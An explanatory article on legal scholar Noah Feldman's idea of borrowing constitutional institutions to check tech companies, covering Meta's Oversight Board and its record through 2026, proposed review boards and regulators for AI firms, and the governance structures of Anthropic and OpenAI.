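# Noah Feldman on constitutional design and the governance of AI companies

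## Who is Noah Feldman, and what did he propose to Facebook?

Noah Feldman (born 1970) is an American legal scholar at Harvard University who works on constitutional law and free speech. He has also helped technology companies design bodies that check their management. In 2018 he proposed that Facebook create a kind of supreme court to rule on which posts may stay on its platform, and the company turned the proposal into the Oversight Board. He later advised the AI company Anthropic on its governance. He argues that companies can borrow the institutions that democracies use to limit governments.

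Feldman wrote his Oxford doctorate on Aristotle's ethics and its reception in Islamic thought, took a law degree at Yale and clerked for Justice David Souter at the US Supreme Court. He has taught at Harvard Law School since 2007. He has also worked with countries writing constitutions. In 2003 he was senior constitutional adviser to the Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led administration of occupied Iraq, and advised on the interim constitution. After the Arab Spring he worked on constitutional design in Tunisia. He has written a column for Bloomberg Opinion since 2012. In 2017 he published a biography of James Madison, whom he calls the chief designer of the US Constitution.

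In 2021 he and Seth Berman founded Ethical Compass Advisors, which advises technology companies on ethical decisions. Its clients have included eBay, TikTok and Meta, as Facebook's parent company renamed itself that year. Feldman therefore works in this field as well as commenting on it. In October 2025, when Harvard named him a University Professor, its highest faculty rank, he said he was writing a book on why being human matters in the age of AI.

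### The idea and its date

Feldman calls his field constitutional design, by which he means managing complex social conflicts by creating governance institutions. He explained the term in GovAI's *Noah Feldman, Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, and Gillian Hadfield on the Design...*, the transcript of a 2020 webinar about the Board at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. Before he applied it to Facebook, he had thought about constitutional design only for states.

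On a visit to California, Feldman was giving a talk on Madison at Stanford and speaking with people at Facebook about content moderation, meaning a platform's decisions about which posts to remove. He connected the two subjects on a long bike ride in the hills behind Palo Alto. "It suddenly hit me: Facebook needs a Supreme Court," he told the law professor Kate Klonick, in a passage from her *New Yorker* article that NextDraft's *Social Order* reproduces.

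Feldman went home and wrote a memo arguing that social media companies should create "quasi-legal systems" to weigh hard questions about speech. He imagined several platforms adopting the practice. Their tribunals could cite judges from different countries, and he thought real courts might one day cite "Facebook and Google opinions." To readers who found a corporate court strange, he pointed out that national legal systems had grown out of more private courts, run by notables or religious authorities. He gave the memo to his friend Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, and she showed it to Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive.

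Accounts differ on when this happened. Allan Dafoe, who hosted the webinar, put the visit in 2017, while a June 2019 Harvard Law School article dated Feldman's first pitch to January 2018. Feldman's own account supports the later date. He said in the webinar, shortly before the Board opened for cases on 22 October 2020, that he had been advising Facebook for about two and three-quarter years, which means he started in or very close to January 2018.

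Zuckerberg was receptive. By Feldman's account, he had been thinking for at least a decade about ways to give up some of his power over such decisions. Facebook took Feldman on as an adviser and asked him for a white paper, and in November 2018 Zuckerberg announced a plan for an independent appeals body. To gather opinions on the plan, the company held six workshops and 22 roundtables with more than 650 people from 88 countries, and received over 1,200 written submissions. *Inside the Making of Facebook's Supreme Court* (Klonick, 2021) describes one of these meetings, where 43 lawyers, academics and media experts gathered in a windowless hotel basement in New York after signing nondisclosure agreements. According to Harvard Law School's summary of the consultation, people most wanted a board whose judgment neither Facebook's management nor governments could influence.

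### What the Board is for, and how it works

Feldman's public case for the Board starts from the view that unelected founders and executives should not have the last word on questions that affect billions of people. His example for the GovAI audience was a post in which the President of the United States attacks Black Lives Matter protesters. Someone has to judge whether the post endangers safety or is part of a political debate that voters need to see, and he thought that decision was much too important to leave to Zuckerberg. He added that reasonable people disagree about such questions, and about less famous ones, such as what counts as hate speech or how much of the human body a picture may show.

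Feldman hoped a better process would produce legitimacy. He uses the word in the philosophers' normative sense, in which a decision process is legitimate if people *ought* to accept it, whether or not they do. He called his proposal an experiment that might fail.

Feldman's model is a constitutional court. Such a court does not answer to whoever made the original decision, works from stated principles, and explains publicly how it balanced conflicting values, which for Facebook means free expression against safety, dignity and equality. Feldman thought nobody had tried this inside a company because people assume that state institutions belong only to the state, a division he calls artificial.

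The Board began with 20 members, including four co-chairs, on three-year terms that renew automatically so that Facebook could not dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling. Facebook and the co-chairs jointly chose the other initial members. A separate trust pays everyone. Facebook put $130 million into it at the start and cannot take the money back. The members apply Facebook's detailed content rules, called its community standards, and above those a short list of company values that Feldman compared to constitutional values. They also draw on international law in their rulings but are not bound by it.

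A case reaches the Oversight Board after a user has run out of appeals inside Meta, or when Meta refers it. According to the home page it launched in 2024, the Board chooses its cases and examines whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. In the first rulings, a panel of five decided by majority, with at least one member from the region where the post originated. Meta must carry out the ruling on the post unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but may decline them.

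One design choice was whether to have a single court for the whole world. Norms differ from place to place, and Feldman's example was that what people wear to the beach in San Jose would be unacceptable on the main street of Jeddah at prayer time. But dividing users by culture means deciding what each culture thinks, and members of a culture disagree too. Some Saudi women, for example, reject the hijab, and others find it liberating. Facebook kept one set of standards because, according to Feldman, dividing users by culture would have been even harder and the company wanted to be a global community.

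### The Trump ruling

The Board issued its first decisions in January 2021. By then Facebook had already referred the case that made the Board famous, the indefinite suspension of Donald Trump's account after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January. On 5 May 2021 the Board upheld the suspension but found that making it indefinite was a penalty without standards. It gave Facebook six months to review the matter under clear rules.

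Many commentators thought the Board had dodged the question. Feldman defended it that week in an interview with Harvard Law Today. "I'm really proud of the Oversight Board for doing oversight," he said. He said the Board had told Facebook that if it was going to restrict expression, it had to do so through clearly stated rules. He replied to the critics that non-lawyers had failed to recognise a remand, the ordinary procedure in which a reviewing court sends a decision back to the body that made it, to be done properly. He thought the Board, like judges, was not suited to making policy in the first instance.

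His interviewer suggested a parallel with *Marbury v. Madison*, the 1803 case in which the US Supreme Court established its power to strike down laws. Feldman found the comparison thoughtful. In both cases a new court established that it could tell the most powerful party it was wrong, but avoided ordering that party to reverse course immediately. His one complaint was that the Board had barely explained why it chose six months, which looked to him more like a compromise than a principled judgment.

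Feldman was still advising Facebook when he said this, so it is an insider's defence. Events supported him on the narrow point. Within a month Facebook replaced Trump's open-ended ban with a two-year suspension, and in early 2023 it let him back, with heavier penalties if he broke the rules again. But the remand also left the company to write the rule and then apply it, a limit that recurs throughout the rest of the Board's history.

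### The record to 2026

By December 2025 the Board had published more than 200 decisions and made 317 recommendations, according to Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a critical assessment at the five-year mark. Four of the Board's first five rulings overturned Facebook, but the Board picks its own cases, so that ratio is a poor guide to how often the company errs. Meta also reverses some decisions after the Board selects a case but before it rules, and the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* classifies these separately as summary decisions.

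The Board's two hundred decisions in five years are a tiny number compared with the amount of content Facebook removes. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who took part in the 2020 webinar, estimated that Facebook removed about 8 billion pieces of content in 2019 alone. She also worried that a court is an elite body. Even Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's co-chairs, told Platformer that it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that single rulings mean much on their own. He thinks a case is useful when the Board can tie it to a wider problem.

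Most of the Board's influence must therefore come through its recommendations, where the numbers are larger. In its five-year report of December 2025, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board says that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's home page, last updated in July 2026, lists 60% of more than 250 as "implemented or in progress". The lower total suggests that the home page figures are old. Both percentages are the Board's measures of its own success, and they count a clearer notification the same as a change in what people may say. Turner (2026), reporting for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that the company had *answered* 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

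Some individual changes are more persuasive than the percentages, and they reach far more people than any ruling on a single post. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta had been removing posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" but which protesters used to mean "down with Khamenei". Meta accepted the Board's reading, and Instagram posts with the slogan rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. The Board also got Meta to let users explain the context of a post when they appeal. In February 2024 Meta received more than 7 million appeals against removals under its hateful conduct rules, and 80% of those users added an explanation.

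The worst blow to the Board's standing came in January 2025, when Meta announced looser rules on hate speech and a new approach to fact-checking without warning the Board. The Board welcomed the news on fact-checking in a response that Platformer called "bizarrely upbeat". A divided Board later upheld Meta's decision to leave up posts in two closely watched cases about anti-trans rhetoric. Over the following months, reports emerged that Meta's policies had allowed its chatbots to engage in "sensual" roleplay with children, and that the company expected to earn billions from scam advertising. Meta disputes much of this, and the Board did not respond publicly.

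The trust protects the money Meta has already paid in, as the Board's report emphasizes, but Meta commits new funds only a couple of years at a time. Klonick suspects that this, as she told Platformer, "limits their willingness to push back". She reluctantly gave the Board a C, but said she would still have gone ahead with the project.

The Board was more assertive in 2026. In June it found that Meta's process for disabling accounts raised "serious questions" of due process, as MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake that contained hate speech against refugees. In an October statement, its co-chairs criticised Meta over the removal of an Instagram account belonging to the "No Kings" protest movement before the US midterm elections, and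 over restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula. They also reminded Meta of its January 2025 promise of more speech and fewer mistakes, and complained that the company still publishes no measure of how well its election work performs, which the Board had requested after Brazil's 2022 election (Oversight Board, 2026).

### The narrow mandate, and Feldman's reply

The board drew criticism before its first ruling. In 2020 a group of prominent opponents of Facebook, who doubted that the official body would achieve anything, set up a rival called the "Real Facebook Oversight Board". On the other side politically, Senator Josh Hawley called the official board a "special censorship committee".

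Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, a researcher at ETH Zurich, made a more precise objection at the GovAI webinar. She admired the design and thought the trust was an elegant way to pay people to judge the company that funded them, but she worried that the Board's mandate was too narrow. A body that reviews individual posts would not touch the algorithms that choose what users see, might not do much about coordinated attacks on democracies, and could not act fast enough to stop something like the livestream of the 2019 Christchurch shooting. Those harms had made users lose trust in Facebook. If regulators took the Board for a solution, it could distract them from the company's most damaging activities.

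Feldman said he agreed with "95%" of this. On the mandate, he replied that a radical experiment should start small. Every constitutional court in the world, he said, has increased its power only gradually, and some have had to retreat after taking too much. He added that no company's directors would have approved a body they expected to destroy the business. Inside Facebook he had heard both that the Board would be so powerful it would shut the company down and that it would be a purely symbolic waste of money. He answered that both were real risks but they could not both come true. Under the founding documents, the mandate was already meant to expand. From its first day, the Board could tell Facebook that its rules did not fit its values and that it should write new ones, which he considered "a very, very great power".

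Six years on, Feldman was right that the Oversight Board's mandate would grow. At first, users could appeal only when Facebook removed a post. From April 2021 they could also challenge posts the company had left up, and in 2024 the Board's remit expanded to cover Threads, Meta's newer text platform. Its review of how Meta disables accounts is the first of its kind. The Board can also move quickly when it chooses to, but ordinary cases can take most of a year. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) records an expedited decision on the violence after Venezuela's election.

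The prediction about power has held up less well. The authority to say "write new rules" turned out to be only the authority to recommend them, and the events of January 2025 showed that Meta could rewrite its rules without telling the Board. The comparison with constitutional courts seems weakest here, because a government that loses in such a court usually cannot quickly change the constitution by itself, while Meta can change its policies whenever it likes and decides how much money the Board gets next. The Board's mandate also widened largely with Meta's permission, because the company had to build the systems that send it new kinds of cases. Fischer's list has held up rather well by comparison. The Board still does not govern what the algorithms promote, and the scandals of 2025 fell mostly outside the cases it hears.

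The hope in Feldman's memo that other companies would join in has not come true either, since by the Board's own account no other platform has followed. In 2021 he listed ways it could happen, from similar boards elsewhere to some form of industry-wide governance, and said it would depend on whether people thought the Board had done its job well. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2024), in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, credited the Board with meaningful independence from Meta and with real reforms, more than many sceptics had expected, but her title calls the promise of legitimacy empty.

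Carozza has come to think that the court analogy was part of the problem. Courts wait for cases and do not comment on events in between, and he told Platformer that imitating them had "constrained" the Board. The October 2026 statement on elections did not decide a case. If the Board gains influence from here, it may do so by acting less like the court Feldman had in mind.

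## How would Feldman adapt public institutions to check AI companies?

In the 2020 GovAI webinar, Feldman said that after his work on content moderation, he was looking for other institutions to adapt. He thought some might suit AI companies better than a court would. He described two: the review boards that vet research in universities and hospitals, and a regulator that an industry sets up for itself.

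The search depends on the same view that lay behind the Board, that the line between public and private institutions is artificial. Feldman thinks that respecting this line means ignoring a lot of experience, because states have made serious attempts to solve the same problems. He advises never rejecting an institution just because it comes from somewhere else, but asking what benefits and drawbacks it had there and how to keep the benefits while reducing the drawbacks. Caputo (2024) later reasoned similarly in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, looking to independent government agencies as a model for AI labs' internal safety teams because he thought the teams would be largely ineffective without independence.

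### Why a company would share power

People often told Feldman that Facebook had created the Board out of self-interest, and he agreed. Facebook's managers and directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, and they would have breached it by giving up power if they believed this would hurt the company. He challenged his listeners to name anyone who had given power away without expecting to gain more by sharing it than by keeping it. Any would-be dictator would like to stay one, he said, but dictatorships are often unstable and dictators often end up dead. He added that public officials have private interests too, as political scientists have spent half a century showing.

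This explains why a company might create a check on itself, but not why anyone should trust the check. Feldman argued that the company needs people's trust and can no longer get it by pretending, so it has to offer real independence, transparency and published reasons. He raised the objection that a company's best strategy might be to appear to give up power while keeping it, and conceded that this might be true. His reply, which he called an empirical claim, was that today's scrutiny makes this very difficult, though it might not have been difficult 25 years earlier.

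He did not say how to test the claim. One way would be to compare companies that have sham oversight bodies with companies that have real ones, and see whether outsiders can tell them apart and whether the companies with sham bodies lose users, staff or political goodwill as a result. It would also help to find rulings that companies obeyed against their business interests. One candidate is the Board's order that Meta take down a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents. Meta complied. Kenji Yoshino, a constitutional lawyer and Board member, recalled on the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) that the members had waited anxiously because Hun Sen could have thrown Facebook out of the country.

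On the same podcast, Klonick said that several other platforms, including TikTok, had considered setting up boards but decided against it because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was. This is less encouraging for Feldman, because it suggests that scrutiny works mainly on companies already in trouble. Yoshino fears that AI companies will wait for a crisis of their own.

Under the fiduciary argument, managers share power because it serves the company, so they also have a reason to take it back when sharing no longer does. Competition can make this happen sooner. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, an essay by a founding member of the Board, gives an example from February 2026, when Anthropic largely removed its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company's chief scientist explained that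 unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A design that relies on self-interest therefore needs commitments that are hard to reverse, such as Facebook's payment into an irrevocable trust.

Allan Dafoe, the webinar's host, suggested that content moderation might be the easiest case, because Facebook's profits depend less on those decisions than on, say, how it personalises advertising or keeps people hooked. Feldman's closing remarks did not address this point. It matters for AI because an outside reviewer would decide whether a company may release its main product.

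### Review boards with a veto

Universities and hospitals set up institutional review boards (IRBs) to approve or reject research plans. Feldman said anyone who has dealt with an IRB knows how powerful it is, and he acknowledged that IRBs can abuse their power. They interest him because they belong to the institution, so their members feel some responsibility for it, but the institution cannot overrule them when they block a study. He also said the members typically come from outside. That overstates their independence, since US federal rules require only one member with no other tie to the institution.

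For AI, an IRB has a clear advantage over a court because it decides before anything happens. The Oversight Board mostly reviews posts after Meta has acted on them, and the Just Security essay argues that a body that responds only after harm has occurred is too slow for AI.

Feldman saw several ways to bring IRBs into companies. A company could create its own and hand it to an independent foundation, much as Facebook did with the Board, though this is expensive and requires a long commitment. Alternatively, a nonprofit foundation could run IRBs and let companies hire them. Feldman was also "toying with" creating a private organisation himself, for-profit or nonprofit, that would maintain IRBs for companies to rent. A company would announce that for the next two or five years it would submit its difficult decisions about deploying AI to one of these boards, which would include AI experts and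 ethicists and represent the interests of people affected.

Feldman wanted the boards' decisions to be "actual choke points" for the company. This follows from his argument about self-interest. The company wants credibility, and the reviewers' approval provides very little of it if they have no power to refuse.

Feldman was already working on the Board when Google's AI ethics council failed, and he took the council as a lesson in "exactly what not to do". Google announced this panel of outside advisers in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested against one of its members. Feldman said that an advisory group appointed by a company is unstable if the company will react badly to criticism of the group's members. The council had no decisions of its own to defend and no protection from Google, which made it easy to dissolve.

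Yoshino's experience complicates the case for a veto. Before he joined the Oversight Board, he kept asking whether its rulings were binding, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for Meta. He now thinks the Board has had its biggest impact through its non-binding recommendations. He said many of the binding rulings corrected mistakes that Meta would have noticed if anyone had looked properly. The veto may still matter, since Meta might pay less attention to advice from a body it never had to obey, but this is hard to prove or disprove.

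Renting reviewers creates a different problem, because a company that pays its own reviewer can choose a lenient one. Drug companies already pay commercial IRBs to review their trials, although Feldman said that IRBs had not really been tried in the corporate sector. The law requires those reviews, but nothing would require an AI company to hire one of Feldman's boards, or to hire it again after an unwelcome decision. A public commitment for several years would help, provided the company could not change reviewers halfway through. Feldman thought the remaining technical issues were solvable, but he did not discuss this one.

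### The lender's secret algorithm

Feldman's main example is a financial technology company that uses its own machine-learning algorithm to judge who is creditworthy. The company wants to keep the algorithm secret, but the public has an interest in knowing whether it discriminates. Programming the algorithm to ignore race does not guarantee that it won't discriminate, because it may use a proxy. For example, where neighbourhoods are segregated, an applicant's address can indicate their race.

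Under Feldman's proposal, the company shows the IRB what is "under the hood" and the reviewers agree not to share it. The reviewers then tell the public that they have looked, that the company uses what they consider the best available techniques for limiting discrimination, and which techniques those are.

Looking inside may not be enough, since nobody can fully interpret some of these algorithms. Feldman was fascinated by the question of what transparency would mean for them. He cited an argument by Talia Gillis, a Columbia law professor who had worked with him at Harvard. She holds that for a range of algorithms, the only really reliable way to detect discrimination is to test them and measure the outcomes. Campaigners have long tested landlords and employers this way, for example by sending similar black and white applicants to ask about the same flat. Reviewers could similarly run the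 lender's algorithm on a large set of applicants and compare who gets a loan and on what terms.

If the reviewers agreed with Gillis, they would certify that they had run such tests and set up a procedure for repeating them as new data came in. They would keep the algorithm secret but publish their approach and the research behind it. Feldman thought they could "probably" publish the results too, or compel the company to do so.

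That "probably" matters because if the reviewers publish only their approach, the public has to take their word that it worked. If they also publish approval rates for different groups, journalists and other researchers can dispute the conclusion. Even then, someone must decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable, and Feldman's example leaves that open.

AI testers have started to use selective confidentiality of this kind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot with Google DeepMind in which some information is kept from the company rather than by it: "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It also describes the founding framework of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. AVERI argues there that credible audits need deep and secure access to non-public information. Feldman's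 IRB would have this kind of access and the power to stop a deployment.

### A regulator for the whole industry

Feldman's other model is an industry-wide body that does roughly what a government agency does. He expected people to compare it to the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood trade group, which its members largely control. He thought companies could create something stronger if the body worked transparently, had independent funding and was independent of the companies that set it up.

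Feldman thinks such a body could be more efficient than a government agency and might keep some secrets better. It could also avoid political interference and the habit of always choosing the most cautious option to escape blame, both of which scientists and companies fear from government regulation. Its designers could pick features from European, Chinese and American regulation.

Feldman did not say where the independent funding would come from, which is a large gap because the companies are the obvious source. The Just Security essay suggests an industry-wide public interest fund, so that no single company could threaten the budget. Yoshino, a member of the Oversight Board, similarly said that if the Board were starting today, many platforms would pay for it, although he would not want one body to have authority over all of them.

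In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, backed a version of this idea by calling for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. He wants to model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees that authority, so it is less purely private than what Feldman described.

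### Hadfield's objection, and regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield liked the idea of hiring an IRB to look at a model in confidence, but her worries about the Board's scale and elite membership extended to borrowed institutions in general. They are very expensive and most people have no access to them, so their rulings are "little pinholes of light". She thinks that norms have to be rooted in the lives of ordinary people, and that a small panel moves decisions further from them.

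Her alternative is regulatory markets, which she had set out with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. AI companies must buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators compete for customers, but one that fails to achieve the government's outcomes can lose its licence. This threat is meant to stop them from competing by being lenient. She and Clark hope competition will attract investment into better methods of regulation.

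A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), uses an example close to Feldman's lender. A government could set thresholds for consumers' access to credit and require the licensed regulators in banking to meet them. Such a rule fills the gap in Feldman's example, because an elected government would decide what result is good enough. The proposal also deals with companies that would rather not hire a reviewer.

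The scheme works only if the government has enough expertise to judge the regulators and its threat to withdraw a licence is believable. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models such a market with game theory, finds that the wrong payments could ruin it. If governments reward regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, companies may adapt to how hard the regulators look, and regulators then have little reason to improve. In the model, it works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the payment when they miss something they should have caught. *Both eyes open* also asks whether AI companies would buy up promising new regulators.

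Hadfield still holds this position. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would have the government license independent organisations to verify AI companies' safety frameworks. They prefer this to "an industry-run body", a preference that conflicts with Feldman's second model.

It is less clear that regulatory markets address her worry about ordinary people. Licensed regulators would be experts too, and the public would influence them only through the government. In the webinar, she separately suggested addressing this worry by building machine-learning models to gauge how large numbers of people react to decisions. Feldman's response was "interesting", "doubtful" and "tell me more". He thought software might detect the general direction of opinion, but that working out what makes a decision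 legitimate was much harder.

### Feldman's case against voting

Feldman accepted that courts and IRBs both rely on small elites, but replied that nobody knows how to do much better. He considered public participation a harder problem than AI. Philosophers have worked on it since Plato and Aristotle, and democracies still struggle with it.

Another weakness of online votes is that voters face no consequences for being silly. Feldman's example was the British poll to name a polar research vessel, which he remembered as a warship. Boaty McBoatface won, and people at Facebook came to use the name as shorthand for the whole problem. The company had also tried letting users vote on changes to its policies, which Feldman called "an utter disaster". Too few people took part, and small organised groups could capture the result.

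The figures support Feldman on turnout. Facebook had promised to treat a vote as binding if 30% of active users took part, but fewer than 700,000 of about a billion did in the last vote, in December 2012. Those who did vote took it seriously. Nearly nine in ten opposed the changes, which included abolishing the votes, but Facebook went ahead. The failure is therefore as much evidence against the threshold Facebook chose as against online voting.

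According to Feldman, Zuckerberg's search for a way to share power had stalled because he assumed that sharing it meant democratising it. A court offered him "devolution, without democratization". Feldman thinks that where mass voting works badly, an institution can gain legitimacy by publishing its reasons and exposing them to intense criticism, much of it from the press and advocacy groups. He pointed to Brexit, where he thinks European regulation seemed illegitimate partly because people saw it as opaque. He did not claim that published reasons were a perfect substitute for votes.

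This is a reasonable defence of the Oversight Board, which publishes its decisions in full. It works less well for the IRB, which appeals to the company partly because it is confidential. Critics can only argue with what they can see, so the more the reviewers agree to keep secret, the less legitimacy their reasons can provide.

### Who has adopted binding review?

No leading AI company has publicly given an outside review board the power to block the training or release of a model. Meta comes closest with its Oversight Board, but the Board's binding power covers individual pieces of content and accounts on Meta's platforms. When Meta renewed the Board's funding in May 2026, the Board said that other companies had "not yet embraced" such scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead elects directors. Illinois will require large AI developers to commission outside audits of their compliance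 with rules from 2028, but the auditors will not have a veto of the kind Feldman proposed.

The Oversight Board has tried to fill the gap itself. In Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*, its co-chair Paolo Carozza described "really preliminary" talks with other technology companies and said that generative AI had created new interest. In February 2026 the Board announced that it would press for safeguards in the design of large language models (Carozza, 2026, *What We’re Working on Next*). By July it was reporting on the models themselves and warned that leading ones might be restricting free expression (Bell, 2026, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*).

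That same month, two Oversight Board members urged AI companies to accept independent bodies that make binding decisions and publish their reasons (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*). Their conditions include funding that the company cannot take back and members whom it can remove only for cause. In October, the Board followed with an open letter to AI builders, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The letter called for diverse overseers who are independent of the companies they oversee, as Sina Finance (2026) reported.

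Meta is one obstacle to the Oversight Board working with AI companies. The Board's legal documents would have to change first, and *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Meta had not moved forward with the changes by May 2026. Meta now competes with these companies, and Board members have seen confidential details of how its moderation works. According to an unnamed source in Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*, some AI companies have privately signalled that they would be open to working with the Board, but none has said so publicly.

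The other obstacle comes from the transparency that Feldman relies on for legitimacy. Yoshino approached companies about joining and had "one door slammed in our face after another". The companies worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. Some also told him they loved the Board's opinions and already used them. Since the Board publishes everything, they could learn from its reasoning for free without having to obey its decisions.

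## What did Feldman help Anthropic build, and how does it differ from OpenAI's structure?

Feldman advised on the design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five outside trustees who own no shares in the company but can elect a majority of its board. Meta instead lets outsiders overrule some of its decisions.

In the 2023 post that introduced the Trust, Anthropic thanked Feldman and Seth Berman, his partner at Ethical Compass Advisors, for "immeasurable assistance" in designing it and red-teaming it (looking for ways it could fail). Anthropic gave the same thanks to John Morley, a Yale law professor, and to lawyers at the firm Wilson Sonsini. Morley and two of those lawyers were Anthropic's outside counsel for the Trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman wrote that they and the company had "worked closely" with Feldman and Berman. In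 May 2024, TIME described Feldman as a former adviser who had been an outside consultant during the earliest stages of Anthropic's governance structure. None of these accounts attributes a particular feature to him.

### The public benefit corporation

In an ordinary company, shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, who often receive part of their pay in shares. This encourages directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anthropic argued that this arrangement works badly when a company's products do great harm to people who never did business with it, as a polluting factory does. It expected AI to have unusually large effects of this kind, and thought laws and social norms had not caught up.

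Anthropic's first step was to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law. A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people the company affects and the public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that it benefits humanity in the long term.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public interest against the price.

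The law gives the public no way to enforce this balance. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Only shareholders can sue, and Delaware requires them to hold 2% of the company or, if it is publicly listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so a fairly small group of investors could now bring a case. They would probably lose, because the law protects any balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not plainly unreasonable. PBC status therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives them little reason to.

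### How the Trust works

The Trust is supposed to supply that reason by changing who chooses the directors. It holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect and remove some of them. Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic raised money so quickly that, by TIME's account, the second and third seats were due in July and November 2024. The board has since grown to seven, and the Trust has four of the seats.

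Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues explained as a way to make trustees evaluate each other often. The other trustees decide whether to renew a term, and such short terms would be dangerous if Anthropic decided instead. The Oversight Board's members have longer terms that renew automatically.

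Trustees can ask for any information they reasonably need, although Anthropic may withhold some, for example to protect customers' confidential data. The company must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, lists transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares among these steps. The warning gives the trustees time to object, but they cannot block anything themselves and have to act through the directors they elected.

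This makes the Trust a much less direct check than the review boards with a veto that Feldman described in 2020. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that, under Anthropic's offering documents, the trustees have no role in day-to-day management or in setting strategy. The Trust also publishes no rulings or reasons, so outsiders can see whom it elects but not what it asked them to do.

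The designers left three ways to change the Trust:

- The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders can make a change without any trustee's consent.

Anthropic calls the last of these a "failsafe". It reasoned that nobody gets such a novel structure right on the first try, so someone must be able to fix it if the trustees refuse. The required supermajority was to grow as the Trust gained power.

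### The OpenAI crisis and the 2025 restructuring

Two months after Anthropic announced the Trust, events at OpenAI, its main competitor, showed how such a structure could fail. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a profit-making company and had no duty to increase investors' profits. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and the staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to fire him, left the board.

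OpenAI's directors had all the legal power they needed to remove Altman. They lost because the staff and Microsoft sided with him, and the company was worth little without its staff and Microsoft's money.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured. Its business became a PBC, like Anthropic, and its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, and it made commitments to them. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop the release of a model.

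| | OpenAI in November 2023 | OpenAI after October 2025 | Anthropic after its 2026 share offering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The nonprofit's board chose its own members | The OpenAI Foundation | The Trust chooses a majority; the founders' votes normally decide the rest |
| What must directors serve? | The nonprofit's mission | Shareholders, affected people and the mission, but only the mission on safety and security | Shareholders, affected people and the mission |
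| Who can undo the arrangement? | The nonprofit's board, under the attorneys general | Chiefly the Foundation, within its commitments to the attorneys general | The trustees with the shareholders, or the founders with the employees (on Mowshowitz's reading) |

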